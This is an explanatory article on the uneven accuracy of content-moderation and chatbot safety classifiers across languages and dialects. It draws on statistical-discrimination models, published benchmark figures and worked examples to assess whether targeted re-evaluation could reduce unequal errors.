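# Uneven accuracy of safety classifiers across languages and user groups, and whether targeted re-evaluation corrects it

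## What a safety classifier does and why its information differs between groups

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of content is to be harmful under a stated policy. The content may be a post on a social network, a prompt to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply. Social networks depend on classifiers because of the volume of posts. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, people post billions of items a day on the company's networks Facebook and Instagram, far more than the thousands of reviewers there could read.

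Classifiers work better for some languages, dialects and groups of users than for others, largely because their makers had more and better examples of some than of others. Lenders have a similar problem with applicants who have no credit history, and researchers who study lending have suggested spending part of the budget on finding out more about those applicants before deciding. This approach may not carry over to moderation, where a decision about one person's post also affects other people.

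### The path of a post

Suppose a man in Nairobi comments on a neighbour's photo in Kiswahili mixed with some English, and one phrase could be a threat or a joke between friends. If he had reposted a known extremist video, software could have matched it against a database of banned material. His comment is new, so it has no match there, and a classifier has to score it.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether content is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes the content, shows it to fewer people, or sends it to a reviewer. The system acts when the model's score passes a threshold, and a platform may set several thresholds. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, describes hate speech classifiers that could send a post to a person at a fairly low score and remove it automatically only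 at a very high one. If those thresholds were 50% and 95%, a comment that scored 62% would go to a reviewer, and one that scored 40% would stay up without review.

Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that software routes the comment to reviewers with the right language and subject expertise and ranks it against everything else in the queue. According to Meta, the ranking depends on how severe the harm could be, how fast the content is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Presumably a model estimates that likelihood. If so, a threat in a language the model handles badly gets a low score and a low place in the queue.

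The reviewer's decision also becomes training data for the model. The author can appeal a removal, and other users can report a comment that the system left up, though Meta's software may also handle the report without human review.

A re-evaluation is a second, more expensive examination before the final decision. It can come from a person, another model or added documents, and Meta increasingly uses models. In January 2025, Kayyali notes, Meta said it had started using large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, to get a second opinion on some content. Language models have since taken over roughly half of the requests that human reviewers used to handle, and Meta plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of reporting by the Financial Times.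 In Meta's tests, the language models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. Some employees complain that the models block or hide harmless posts, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on the same reporting. Both accounts can be true, because accuracy can improve on average across all content while getting worse in a small language. Meta compares each new system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), but the quality of that comparison is limited by the supply of experienced reviewers in each language.

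Chatbot developers use similar classifiers, one to score the user's prompt before the model answers and another to score the answer before or while the user reads it. A high score stops the exchange or triggers a refusal. Because the reply has to go out within seconds, only another model can do a second check at that stage, though people can still examine the account afterwards.

### Counting the errors

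Take 1,000 posts, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier with a single threshold. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 10%. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false flag rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

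Mistakes look much more common when measured as a share of flagged posts. Of the 125 flagged posts, 45 (36%) are harmless, so the classifier's precision is 64%. A platform can truthfully publish either kind of number, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives both. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content that quarter, and about one removal in ten was wrong. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures are global, so errors in a language with few speakers barely affect them. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because the classifier in the table gets 935 of 1,000 posts right, while one that never flagged anything would get 900 right.

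A base rate of 10% is also far too high for most kinds of harm. Meta's nearest published measure is prevalence, which counts views instead of posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts it at 0.15% to 0.16% for violent and graphic content on Facebook in late 2025. At a base rate of 0.2%, the classifier in the table would flag about 50 harmless posts in every 1,000 and catch one or two harmful ones. This is a good reason to require a very high score before removing anything automatically, but raising the threshold also lets more harmful posts through. Meta accepted more missed violations in exchange for fewer wrongful removals when it announced in January 2025 that its filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content".

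A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the posts it scores at 30% are harmful. Calibration in every language is worth having, but a score can be calibrated and still carry no information about which posts are harmful. Suppose a classifier can't interpret Kiswahili and gives every Kiswahili post a score of 10%, which happens to be the base rate of harmful posts in that language. Its Kiswahili scores are perfectly calibrated, but they all fall below any threshold that a platform would plausibly use, so the detection rate is zero.

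### Applicants without files, languages without data

Lenders face this problem too. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2020) starts with the roughly one in seven US households that want a small loan but often can't get one because they have little or no formal credit history. Most of these households have a regular income and usually pay their bills on time, but a lender who can't see that has to rely on proxies or on what is typical of people like the applicant. In one of the paper's simulations, the lender initially knows only a group average: 60% of the people in the data who don't own their home are creditworthy. The lender therefore assigns each of them a 60% chance of being creditworthy, whether or not they are reliable.

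The problem also affects people who do have a credit file. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used US credit scores are noisier indicators of default for historically under-served groups. Most of the noise came from the underlying data, such as thin credit files, rather than from a badly fitted scoring model. They estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would cut the disparity in mortgage approval rates by about half. If moderation resembles lending in this respect, a better model trained on the same data will help less than one might hope.

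A language's stock of digital text and labelled examples is its equivalent of a credit file. Ten of the world's roughly 7,000 languages make up 82% of internet content, according to *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* (Mukherjee and Mathew, 2026). Languages with little text and few labelled examples are called low-resource, and the labels they do have may be poor. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic. Companies had hired too few annotators who speak the languages, and the languages had changed. Mixing two languages in one sentence, as the man in Nairobi did, makes classification even harder. The classifier scores his comment by its resemblance to other people's posts,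 many of them in other languages, and by whichever individual words appeared in its training data.

Those single words can mislead a classifier. Meta told its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, that the most moderated word on its platforms was "shaheed", an Arabic term with several meanings. Kayyali adds that advocates from Arabic-speaking countries had complained for years about how Meta treated the word. A model that relies on such a word has a misleading signal, meaning that some feature of the group's speech moves the score in the wrong direction. This differs from a weak signal, where harmful and harmless posts get similar scores.

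Meta (2026) says that its newer AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Many more posts will therefore get a score, but the coverage figure doesn't measure how informative those scores are in smaller languages. The models are retrained on reviewers' decisions, so they get few corrections in languages with few reviewers.

### Paying to find out more

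Cai and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a small example. A lender has $2,000. Each loan costs $400, and a closer check on an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have rich credit histories, and lending to any of them has an expected social value of $750. Eight have no credit history. Lending to half of these would be worth $1,000 each, and lending to the other half would be worth nothing. The lender can't tell them apart without a check, so the expected value of lending to any one of them is $500. If the lender checks nobody, it lends to the five applicants with credit histories, for a total expected value of $3,750. If it instead spends $400 checking all eight applicants without histories, it expects to find four good borrowers and lends to them, for a total of $4,000.

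So the total goes up, and every loan goes to the group that looked worse at the start. The five applicants with good files now get no loans, though Cai and colleagues say little about this. The result also depends on the price of a check. By the same arithmetic, the lender does better to check nobody if a check costs more than about $67.

Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, calls this kind of strategy "affirmative information". Affirmative action, by contrast, lowers the threshold for a group without learning more about its members. The counterpart of affirmative information in moderation is targeted re-evaluation, which directs second looks towards the groups the classifier has the least information about.

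### Who bears each error

The comparison with lending is imperfect because a loan benefits the applicant, while a flag burdens the author and any benefit goes to other people.

When a classifier misses a threat, the failure can harm the person threatened. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) points to past moderation failures in the Global South after which online abuse turned into offline persecution. Flagging a harmless post harms its author and sometimes the wider public. Kayyali describes how human rights documentation disappeared from YouTube and other platforms after Google began using machine learning against extremist content in 2017; a project of the Syrian Archive, which preserves such material, helped restore over 650,000 items. Mukherjee and Mathew point out that repeated removals can also silence people who have done nothing wrong.

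The same community often suffers both errors. York and McSherry describe documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, according to which the company's algorithms for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, while its systems also missed many instances of hate speech. They don't say what the 77% is a share of, but it is probably a share of deletions, since it can hardly be a share of all nonviolent Arabic posts. An Arabic speaker could have a harmless post deleted and also receive a threat that the systems missed. Moving the threshold only reduces one of these harms by increasing the other within the same community. Better information could reduce both, which is the main attraction of re-evaluation.

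The lending results need adjusting before anyone applies them to posts. Reich argues that lenders should give creditworthy people in every group an equal chance of a loan, but that it may not matter whether people who won't repay have equal chances too. On this view, a lender can often ignore differences between groups in the false positive rate, which is the share of people who won't repay but are approved anyway. A moderator can't ignore these differences, because a false positive in moderation means removing an innocent person's post.

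The effect of a check on the person examined also depends on what would have happened without it. The applicants without histories in the example above would have been refused a loan, so a check could only help them, just as it can only help an author whose post was about to be removed. But if the post was going to stay up, a check can only hurt its author, and any benefit goes to the people the post might have harmed. A platform that re-evaluates only the posts it was about to remove will therefore make fewer wrongful removals but will never raise its detection rate. Catching the threats that the classifier misses requires checking posts with low scores.

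The lender also pays for checks and loans out of the same $2,000, whereas a platform spends almost nothing to remove a post. Moderation is limited by reviewing capacity, so each hour of review that a platform pays for in Kiswahili leaves one hour less for English.

The remaining questions are whether targeted re-evaluation narrows the gap in detection rates between groups, and whether it lowers aggregate welfare, meaning the total harm prevented across all people minus wrongful removals and the cost of review. Mukherjee and Mathew call spending money where most of the users are the "welfare maximizing approach", and they argue against it on behalf of smaller, more vulnerable communities. But counting users is a poor way to maximize welfare, because the total depends on how many decisions the next hour of review would change for the better. After years of investment in English, that hour may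 well improve more decisions in Kiswahili. It may also improve fewer, if harmful posts are rare in Kiswahili or the reviewers are no better than the classifier.

The answer also depends on how many wrongful removals one would accept to stop one threat. For lending, Cai and colleagues could assume a social value of $1,000 for a loan that the borrower repays and a loss of $200 for a default. There are no agreed values for wrongful removals and missed threats in speech.

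## How weak information turns into unequal errors

### An employer and an unreliable test

The idea that poor measurement alone can hurt a group comes from labour economics. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) considered an employer who can't observe applicants' skill and has only a test score, which equals true skill plus random error. A very high score is probably due partly to luck, so the employer's best guess lies between the score and the average for the applicant's group. It equals γ times the score plus (1 − γ) times the group average, where γ is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. If the group average is 50 and an applicant scores 90, the best guess is 82 with a reliability of 0.8 and 66 with a reliability of 0.4.

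Suppose that two groups are equally skilled but a test measures skill less accurately for one of them. Aigner and Cain had Black and white workers in mind, and cited evidence that the SAT, a US college admissions test, predicted grades less reliably for Black students. If employers pay everyone according to the best guess of their skill, high scorers in the poorly measured group earn less than high scorers in the other group, and low scorers earn more than the other group's low scorers. These differences cancel out, so the two groups earn the same on average.

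The gains and losses stop cancelling out once the employer hires only above a cutoff, because the low scorers who would have gained now get no job. In Aigner and Cain's extreme case, the test measures white applicants' skill perfectly and Black applicants' skill not at all, and the employer hires anyone whose predicted skill is above average. Half of the white applicants get jobs and none of the Black applicants do, although the two groups are equally skilled and the employer has no prejudice. The classifier that gives every Kiswahili post a score of 10% fails in the same way, but it misses threats instead of skilled workers.

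Aigner and Cain doubted that unreliable tests explained much of the actual pay gap, partly because a large gap would give someone an incentive to develop better tests for the disadvantaged group. That objection seems weaker for content moderation. A platform earns little from a better Kiswahili classifier, and a person who receives a threat that the classifier missed can't easily switch to a platform with a better one.

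### Scores that shrink towards the average

In Aigner and Cain's model, the score is a raw measurement, and the employer adjusts it. Reich treats the score, S, as the best estimate of true quality, A, from the available data, so the score already includes the adjustment. This is closer to how a trained classifier works. In moderation, A is how harmful a post really is.

We can write A = S + ε, where ε is the part of the post's harmfulness that can't be predicted from the data. If S is the best estimate, ε is uncorrelated with S, since the classifier could have used any correlation between them to improve S. The signal strength, γ, is then the share of the variance of A that S captures.

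What score should a post of harmfulness a expect? If S and ε both follow bell curves, the answer lies on the straight line that best predicts S from A. The slope of that line is the covariance of S and A divided by the variance of A. Because S and ε are uncorrelated, the covariance is just the variance of S, so the slope is γ. The line passes through the group's mean, μ, which gives:

expected score = (1 − γ)μ + γa

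With γ = 1, a post's expected score is its true harmfulness. As γ falls, the expected score moves closer to the group average, and with γ = 0 every post gets that average.

When the signal is weak, the score also depends more on the group average. Suppose two posts both have harmfulness 2, but one comes from a group whose average is 0 and the other from a group whose average is −0.5. The second post's expected score is lower by 0.1 if γ is 0.8, and by 0.3 if γ is 0.4. So a classifier is more likely to miss a threat in a community where threats are rare, especially when the signal is weak.

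Reich's Theorem 1 applies when two groups have different base rates and the classifier makes some false positives and some false negatives in each. The group with the lower base rate can have a detection rate at least as high as the other group's only if it makes up a larger share of flagged posts than of harmful posts, or if the classifier is more accurate for it, meaning that a flag is at least as likely to be right and an unflagged post is more likely to be harmless.

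This is because the detection rate equals precision times the number of flagged posts, divided by the number of harmful posts. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 125 of 1,000 posts and caught 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose a second language has 100 harmful posts among 2,000. If the platform flags 125 posts there too, it catches 80 harmful ones only if 64% of its flags are right, the same share as in the first language, even though harmful posts are half as common. If it instead keeps the first language's detection rate of 80% and false flag rate of 5%, it flags 175 posts, 95 of them harmless.

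Removing group membership from the data, which lenders often do to be fair, doesn't help, and Reich shows why. In the model, the lender never sees the group, but the financial data already account for the difference in average ability between groups. Two applicants with the same score therefore have the same expected ability whichever groups they belong to, so a lender who found out the group would make the same decisions. The group averages have their effect earlier, when the classifier turns the data into a score. Moderators would gain even less from hiding a post's language, because the words are the data, and deleting the language label doesn't make a classifier any better at interpreting Kiswahili.

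Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, go further and argue that group-blind rules may be misguided when one group's data are noisier. Their model is a test with three possible results: clearly qualified, clearly unqualified and muddled. Suppose a moderation classifier gets a clear and correct result on 80% of English posts and 40% of Kiswahili posts, whether or not they are harmful, and a muddled result on the rest. If the platform leaves all muddled posts up, it catches 80% of harmful posts in English and 40% in Kiswahili, and flags nothing by mistake. It could raise Kiswahili detection to 80% by removing two-thirds of the muddled Kiswahili posts at random, but it would then also remove 40% of harmless Kiswahili posts and still no harmless English ones. Whatever the platform does with muddled posts, the detection rate exceeds the false flag rate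 by 80 points in English and by 40 in Kiswahili, so it can never equalize both rates across the two languages, even if harmful posts are equally common in each.

### Two groups with identical posts

Theorem 1 doesn't cover groups with equal base rates, but Reich's formula does. Suppose harmfulness has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each of two languages. A post counts as harmful if its true harmfulness is above 1, which makes about 16% of posts harmful. The system flags a post if its score is above 1. The signal strength is 0.8 in the first language and 0.4 in the second.

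A clearly harmful post might have a true harmfulness of 2. In the first language, its expected score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Actual scores scatter around this with a standard deviation of √(γ(1 − γ)), or 0.4, so the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the expected score and the system flags the post about 93% of the time. In the second language, the expected score is 0.8, which is below the threshold, and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the system flags the post about 34% of the time.

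An ordinary post, with a true harmfulness of 0, has an expected score of 0 in both languages. But scores vary more in the second language, so the system flags such a post 2.1% of the time there, compared with 0.6% in the first. For these two posts, both errors are more common in the second language, even though speakers of the two languages write exactly the same mix of content.

The second language has fewer false flags overall than the first. Across all posts, its weaker signal lowers the detection rate from 64% to 23% and the false flag rate from 3.5% to 2.5%. The false flag rate falls because most false flags in the first language are on borderline posts just under the threshold, and a weak signal lowers those posts' scores too. Posts with a true harmfulness below about 0.39 are more likely to be flagged in the second language than in the first, while those above it are less likely to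 be. As a result, more of the second language's false flags fall on completely ordinary posts. Its flags are also less reliable, with about 37% of them wrong, compared with 22% in the first language.

*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) proved the general result for a selective university that has less precise information about one of two equally able groups. The university admits too few members of that group, and its most able applicants have a lower chance of admission than equally able applicants from the other group. The gap closes again at the very top, because exceptional applicants can be recognized even from imprecise information. By the same reasoning, the system in the example flags a post of harmfulness 4 about 89% of the time in the second language. It mostly misses posts that are clearly harmful but not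 extreme.

The lower false flag rate doesn't make up for the missed harm. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, weight each mistake by how far the true value lies from the threshold, so missing a death threat counts more than missing a mild insult. They prove that, with a fixed threshold, scaling up the error in an assessment never reduces the total loss. They model raw noise, without shrinkage, but the same measure works for the example above. By that measure, the classifier delivers about 71% of the benefit of a perfect classifier in the first language and about 18% in the second.

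### High and low thresholds

A weak signal reduces detection in the example because the threshold is above the group mean, so shrinkage pulls scores down, away from the threshold. If the threshold and the line between harmless and harmful were both at −1 instead, about 84% of posts would be harmful, and shrinkage would pull scores up past the threshold. As γ fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the detection rate would rise from 96.5% to 97.5%, but the false flag rate would rise from 36% to 77%. Speakers of the poorly measured language would then mainly face wrongful removal.

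Reich calls lending markets with high cutoffs "cherry-picking" and those with low cutoffs "lemon-dropping". Moderation is mostly cherry-picking, because harm is rare. With a base rate of 0.2%, the threshold in the example would be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. The system would then catch about 22% of harmful posts with the stronger signal and fewer than one in 500 with the weaker one. Real harmfulness is unlikely to follow a bell curve that far from the mean, so the exact figures aren't reliable. We can be more confident that the rarer the harm, the more strongly a post has to stand out before a classifier will flag it.

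Low thresholds do occur in some settings. If a queue contains only posts that another system has already flagged, most of them may well be harmful. A second check based on little information about the language will then tend to confirm the removals, whether or not they were correct.

Platforms that require near-certainty before removing a post widen the gap further. In the example, a score of 1 corresponds to a 50% chance that the post is harmful. If the platform requires a 95% chance, the score has to reach about 1.7 with the stronger signal and 2.3 with the weaker one, because more doubt remains at any given score. The system would catch about 16% of harmful posts in the first language and about 0.1% in the second. Aigner and Cain found something similar for risk-averse employers, who mark down everyone in the poorly measured group, including people with average scores. Meta's January 2025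 decision to require much higher confidence before removing content probably reduced detection most in the languages where its classifiers had the weakest signals, provided that the scores reflected the greater uncertainty in those languages.

### When scores don't shrink enough

That proviso matters because real scores seem to shrink too little. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each possible answer, which is what an automated filter needs. The models answered matching questions in English and 13 other languages. In the other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil, doubling the error rate. The mismatch was worst for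 safety questions in Swahili, where confidence minus accuracy was 11.6 points higher than in English.

A separate threshold for Tamil could restore 95% accuracy, but the models would then decide only 60% of the Tamil questions on their own, compared with 85% in English. Du and colleagues measured a model's confidence in the answer it chose, whether "harmful" or "harmless", so their results don't show whether scores for harm are too high or too low.

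Too little shrinkage can reverse the result for false flags. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) studied a decision-maker who picks the candidates with the highest noisy estimates, regardless of group and without correcting for the noise. A noisier group has more extreme scores, so it is over-represented when the decision-maker selects fewer than half of the candidates and under-represented when they select more than half.

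The table below shows the results of both kinds of scoring for the two languages in the example. The face-value scores contain the same information as the shrunken ones, but without the adjustment for noise.

| Share that the system flags | Strong signal, shrunken | Weak signal, shrunken | Strong signal, face value | Weak signal, face value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts of harmfulness 2 | 93% | 34% | 98% | 79% |
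| Posts of harmfulness 0 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 21% |
| All harmful posts | 64% | 23% | 78% | 65% |
| All harmless posts | 3.5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 19% |

With face-value scores, a weaker signal makes both error rates worse for the group as a whole. In the table, a platform with well-adjusted scores in English and face-value scores in a poorly measured language would find almost the same detection rate in both (64% and 65%). It might conclude that it was treating them equally, even though its false flag rate would be more than five times as high in the second language.

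If the models that Du and colleagues tested are typical, most classifiers fall somewhere between the two kinds of scoring. A weak signal should then lower detection, but it could either raise or lower the number of false flags. The leaked documents on Arabic at Meta describe both wrongful deletions and missed hate speech, which fits overconfident scores better than fully shrunken ones. But scores that were wrong in a consistent direction could also explain these errors.

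### Weak signals and misleading ones

Reich's model excludes that kind of error by assuming that posts that score 1 have an average harmfulness of 1 in every group, however uncertain each score is. This assumption fails when a signal is misleading.

Suppose the classifier in the first language, where the signal is strong, adds 0.5 to the score of every post in a certain dialect because it treats some everyday words as insults. The system then flags about 11% of ordinary posts in that dialect, up from 0.6%, and catches almost every post of harmfulness 2. When scores shift up or down like this, the false flag rate and the detection rate move in the same direction as the scores. With a weak signal and a high threshold, by contrast, the system misses most of the harm.

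*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a nearly pure case of a misleading signal in Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity. The test set was 77,000 simple sentences built from templates, half of them toxic. Among sentences containing the word "homosexual", an early version of the model separated toxic from harmless well, scoring the toxic sentence higher 98% of the time. But the word also raised the scores of harmless sentences, often above those of openly abusive ones. When harmless sentences containing the word were compared with toxic sentences from the rest of the test set, the toxic sentence scored higher only 43% of the time. In a later version, after the developers had added harmless training examples with such words, it scored higher 91% of the time.

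In real short comments about gay people, the early model's scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost completely, and both were high. The scores therefore barely separated the two groups and made harmless comments look toxic.

A constant bias in a group's scores is easy to correct once someone knows about it. Aigner and Cain note in a footnote that an employer who knows a test understates one group's skill by a fixed amount can add that amount back. Garg and colleagues assume that their university makes this correction, but it still can't identify the best applicants in the poorly measured group. In the dialect example, raising the threshold by 0.5 for posts in that dialect restores the original error rates exactly, but no threshold change can restore them when the problem is a weak signal.

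Hiding group membership makes no difference when the score is weak but unbiased, but it does damage when the score is misleading, because a platform that doesn't know which posts are in the dialect can't correct their scores.

However, few real distortions are the same for every post. The word "shaheed" may raise the score of a post that contains it, but not the scores of the same author's other posts, and how misleading the increase is depends on which meaning of the word the author intended. Lowering the scores of all Arabic posts to compensate would cause the classifier to miss more threats in posts without the word. If the distortion varies unpredictably from post to post, it acts as noise and makes the score less informative.

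The type of fault also affects how many posts benefit from a re-evaluation. Careful checks on a modest sample of posts in a dialect could reveal a constant shift in the classifier's scores, which the platform could then correct for every later post in that dialect with little extra work. When the signal is weak, a check settles only the post the reviewer examined, unless the platform uses the results to train a better model.

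## The languages and dialects where classifiers do worst

The signal strengths of 0.8 and 0.4 in the worked example were invented. Nobody can observe exactly how harmful a real post is, so researchers collect items that people have labelled harmful or harmless and count a classifier's mistakes on them. Many report a single number, F1, which is twice the product of precision and the detection rate, divided by their sum. The classifier that flagged 125 of 1,000 posts, with a precision of 64% and a detection rate of 80%, has an F1 of 71. A low F1 can come from missed harm, false flags or both.

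### Ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in English and ten African languages. Eight were guard models, which are safety classifiers for chatbots, and seven were general-purpose language models doing the same job. Each model received a set of rules and a conversation, and decided whether the chatbot had broken a rule.

The test items are based on questions that experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and lawyers, wrote for a Google-led project. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules. Two other language models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate translated everything into the ten languages. After discarding poor translations, the researchers had 2,307 items in African languages. The table gives F1 for some of the models and the average for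 all 15.

| Model | Type | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | General-purpose | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Guard, applies any rules | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | Guard, applies any rules | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | Guard, fixed categories, multilingual | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
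| PolyGuard | Guard, fixed categories, multilingual | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard, fixed categories | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard | Guard, fixed categories | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Average of all 15 | | 83.5 | 66.7 | 61.7 |

Translating the conversation out of English lowers the average score by about 17 points, and translating the rules as well lowers it by another 5. Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules stayed in English, so a platform may get better results by leaving its classifier's rules untranslated. The best models scored about 98 in English, which suggests that the violations were easy to spot for any model that understood the text. Most of the drop in other languages is therefore probably due to trouble with the language or bad translations, rather than difficulty judging what counts as harm.

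An F1 in the 60s is worse than it looks because about half of the conversations broke a rule, so a model that flagged every conversation would score about 67, the same as CultureGuard in the last column. NeMoGuard scored 1.4, which means it caught at most 1.4% of violations. The guard models with fixed categories can't apply the test's rules, which partly explains their low scores in English but not why NeMoGuard's score fell almost to zero in other languages.

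Most models missed a larger share of violations in the African languages than in English, although PolyGuard and CultureGuard missed the most in English. When everything was translated, error rates were 24% in Kiswahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The Luganda and Nyanja figures come from only 74 and 39 test items, compared with 435 for Kiswahili.

The translations could make the measured accuracy too low or too high. The researchers set the quality cutoff by having one native speaker in each of four languages check 20 items. Any translation errors that got through would make the models look worse than they are. But machine translations contain little slang or mixing of languages, so real conversations may be harder for the models than the translated ones.

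Classifiers also miss many harmful prompts in widely spoken languages. *CultureGuard* (2025), which introduced the model of the same name, reports detection rates for harmful prompts in seven languages, none of them African. Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2, an older guard model, caught 70% of the harmful prompts in its best language and between 11% and 24% in each of the other six. PolyGuard caught 80% in its best language and 44% to 47% in the others. The strongest version of CultureGuard, trained on culturally adapted examples, did only slightly better, catching 81% in its best language and 47% to 50% in the others.

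### Where the language gap comes from

The most obvious cause is a lack of research and labelled examples. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, reviewed 207 studies. Of these, 189 dealt only or mainly with English, and just 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, in which English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Languages like Kiswahili and Telugu mostly appeared in studies that covered many languages at once, which leaves little room to examine the slurs and taboos of any one of them.

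Developers also overlook many languages in safety training. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading language models with published reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports mentioned multilingual safety training. None of the 15 models that Abdullahi and colleagues tested had been trained on African-language examples of rules and conversations.

A second cause is tokenization. Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are strings of characters that were common in the text used to build the software. Since much of that text is English, a frequent English word is usually a single token, while an Amharic word may break into many fragments that the model has rarely seen together. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers examine the output of four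 small language models. The speakers found corrupted script and endlessly repeated prompts in Amharic. Lucas and colleagues cite research showing that users of some non-Latin scripts pay up to 5.6 times as much for an equivalent exchange with a chatbot, because their text takes more tokens. An unfamiliar script can't be the whole explanation, because the models in UbuntuGuard did much worse in Ewe, Luganda and Nyanja, which all use the Latin alphabet, than in Kiswahili.

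Developers often try to fill in missing examples by translating English ones. They also count on classifiers to apply what they learned in one language to another. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a classifier on 13 languages with plenty of data and offer it for use in 100. These methods are much better than nothing, but Lucas and colleagues point out that machine translations have simpler sentences and odder word combinations than what people actually write. Translations also contain only the kinds of abuse that someone first expressed in English, so a classifier can learn the Kiswahili version of an English threat from them but not a slur that exists only in Kiswahili.

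Local slang is hard to classify even when it uses familiar words. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which some people in South-East Asia use to disparage people of Asian descent who, in their view, have given up their culture for a Western one. A classifier trained only on examples where the word means the fruit will miss the insult. A classifier could also wrongly flag a Chinese word for "penis", which people use both as a swear word and as praise for someone with remarkable talent.

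People also write the same language in different ways. *BanglaShield* (2026) gives an example of a harmful request in Bangla. All six guard models in the example flagged it in Bangla script, but five passed it when the writer mixed Bangla with English. The researchers presumably chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The comment by the man in Nairobi poses the same problem. A classifier that does well on the standard written form of a language may not do as well on what its speakers post.

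Classifiers are more often criticized for missing harm in smaller languages, but they can also flag too much outside English. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, mentions findings of excessive flagging in German, which has plenty of digital text.

### How ordinary words become signs of abuse

A classifier learns which words tend to appear in harmful examples. Hateful posts usually mention the people they attack, and hate speech datasets contain relatively few ordinary posts about those people. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined sentences containing neutral words for minority groups from HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts. Annotators had labelled 85% of these sentences as hate speech.

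Suppose half the sentences in a training set are hateful, but 85% of the sentences that mention a certain group are. The odds that a sentence is hateful are 1 to 1 overall and about 5.7 to 1 if it mentions the group. A simple classifier will learn to multiply the odds by about 5.7 whenever the group's name appears. A harmless post that would score 15% without the name will score 50% with it. If posts about the group on the actual platform are no more likely to be hateful than other posts, this whole increase is an error.

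In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial services that websites can use to screen comments: Perspective and the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. On HateXplain, a dataset of mostly explicit language, the services flagged between 41% and 77% of the harmless sentences. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written sentences that express prejudice without slurs, the main problem was missing hateful sentences. Amazon, Microsoft and Perspective each missed more than half of them. Perspective flagged 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless sentences but caught only 25% of the hateful ones.

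For some groups, Google's service instead flagged too many harmless sentences. Hartmann and colleagues gave it 200 hateful and 200 harmless ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, and it flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

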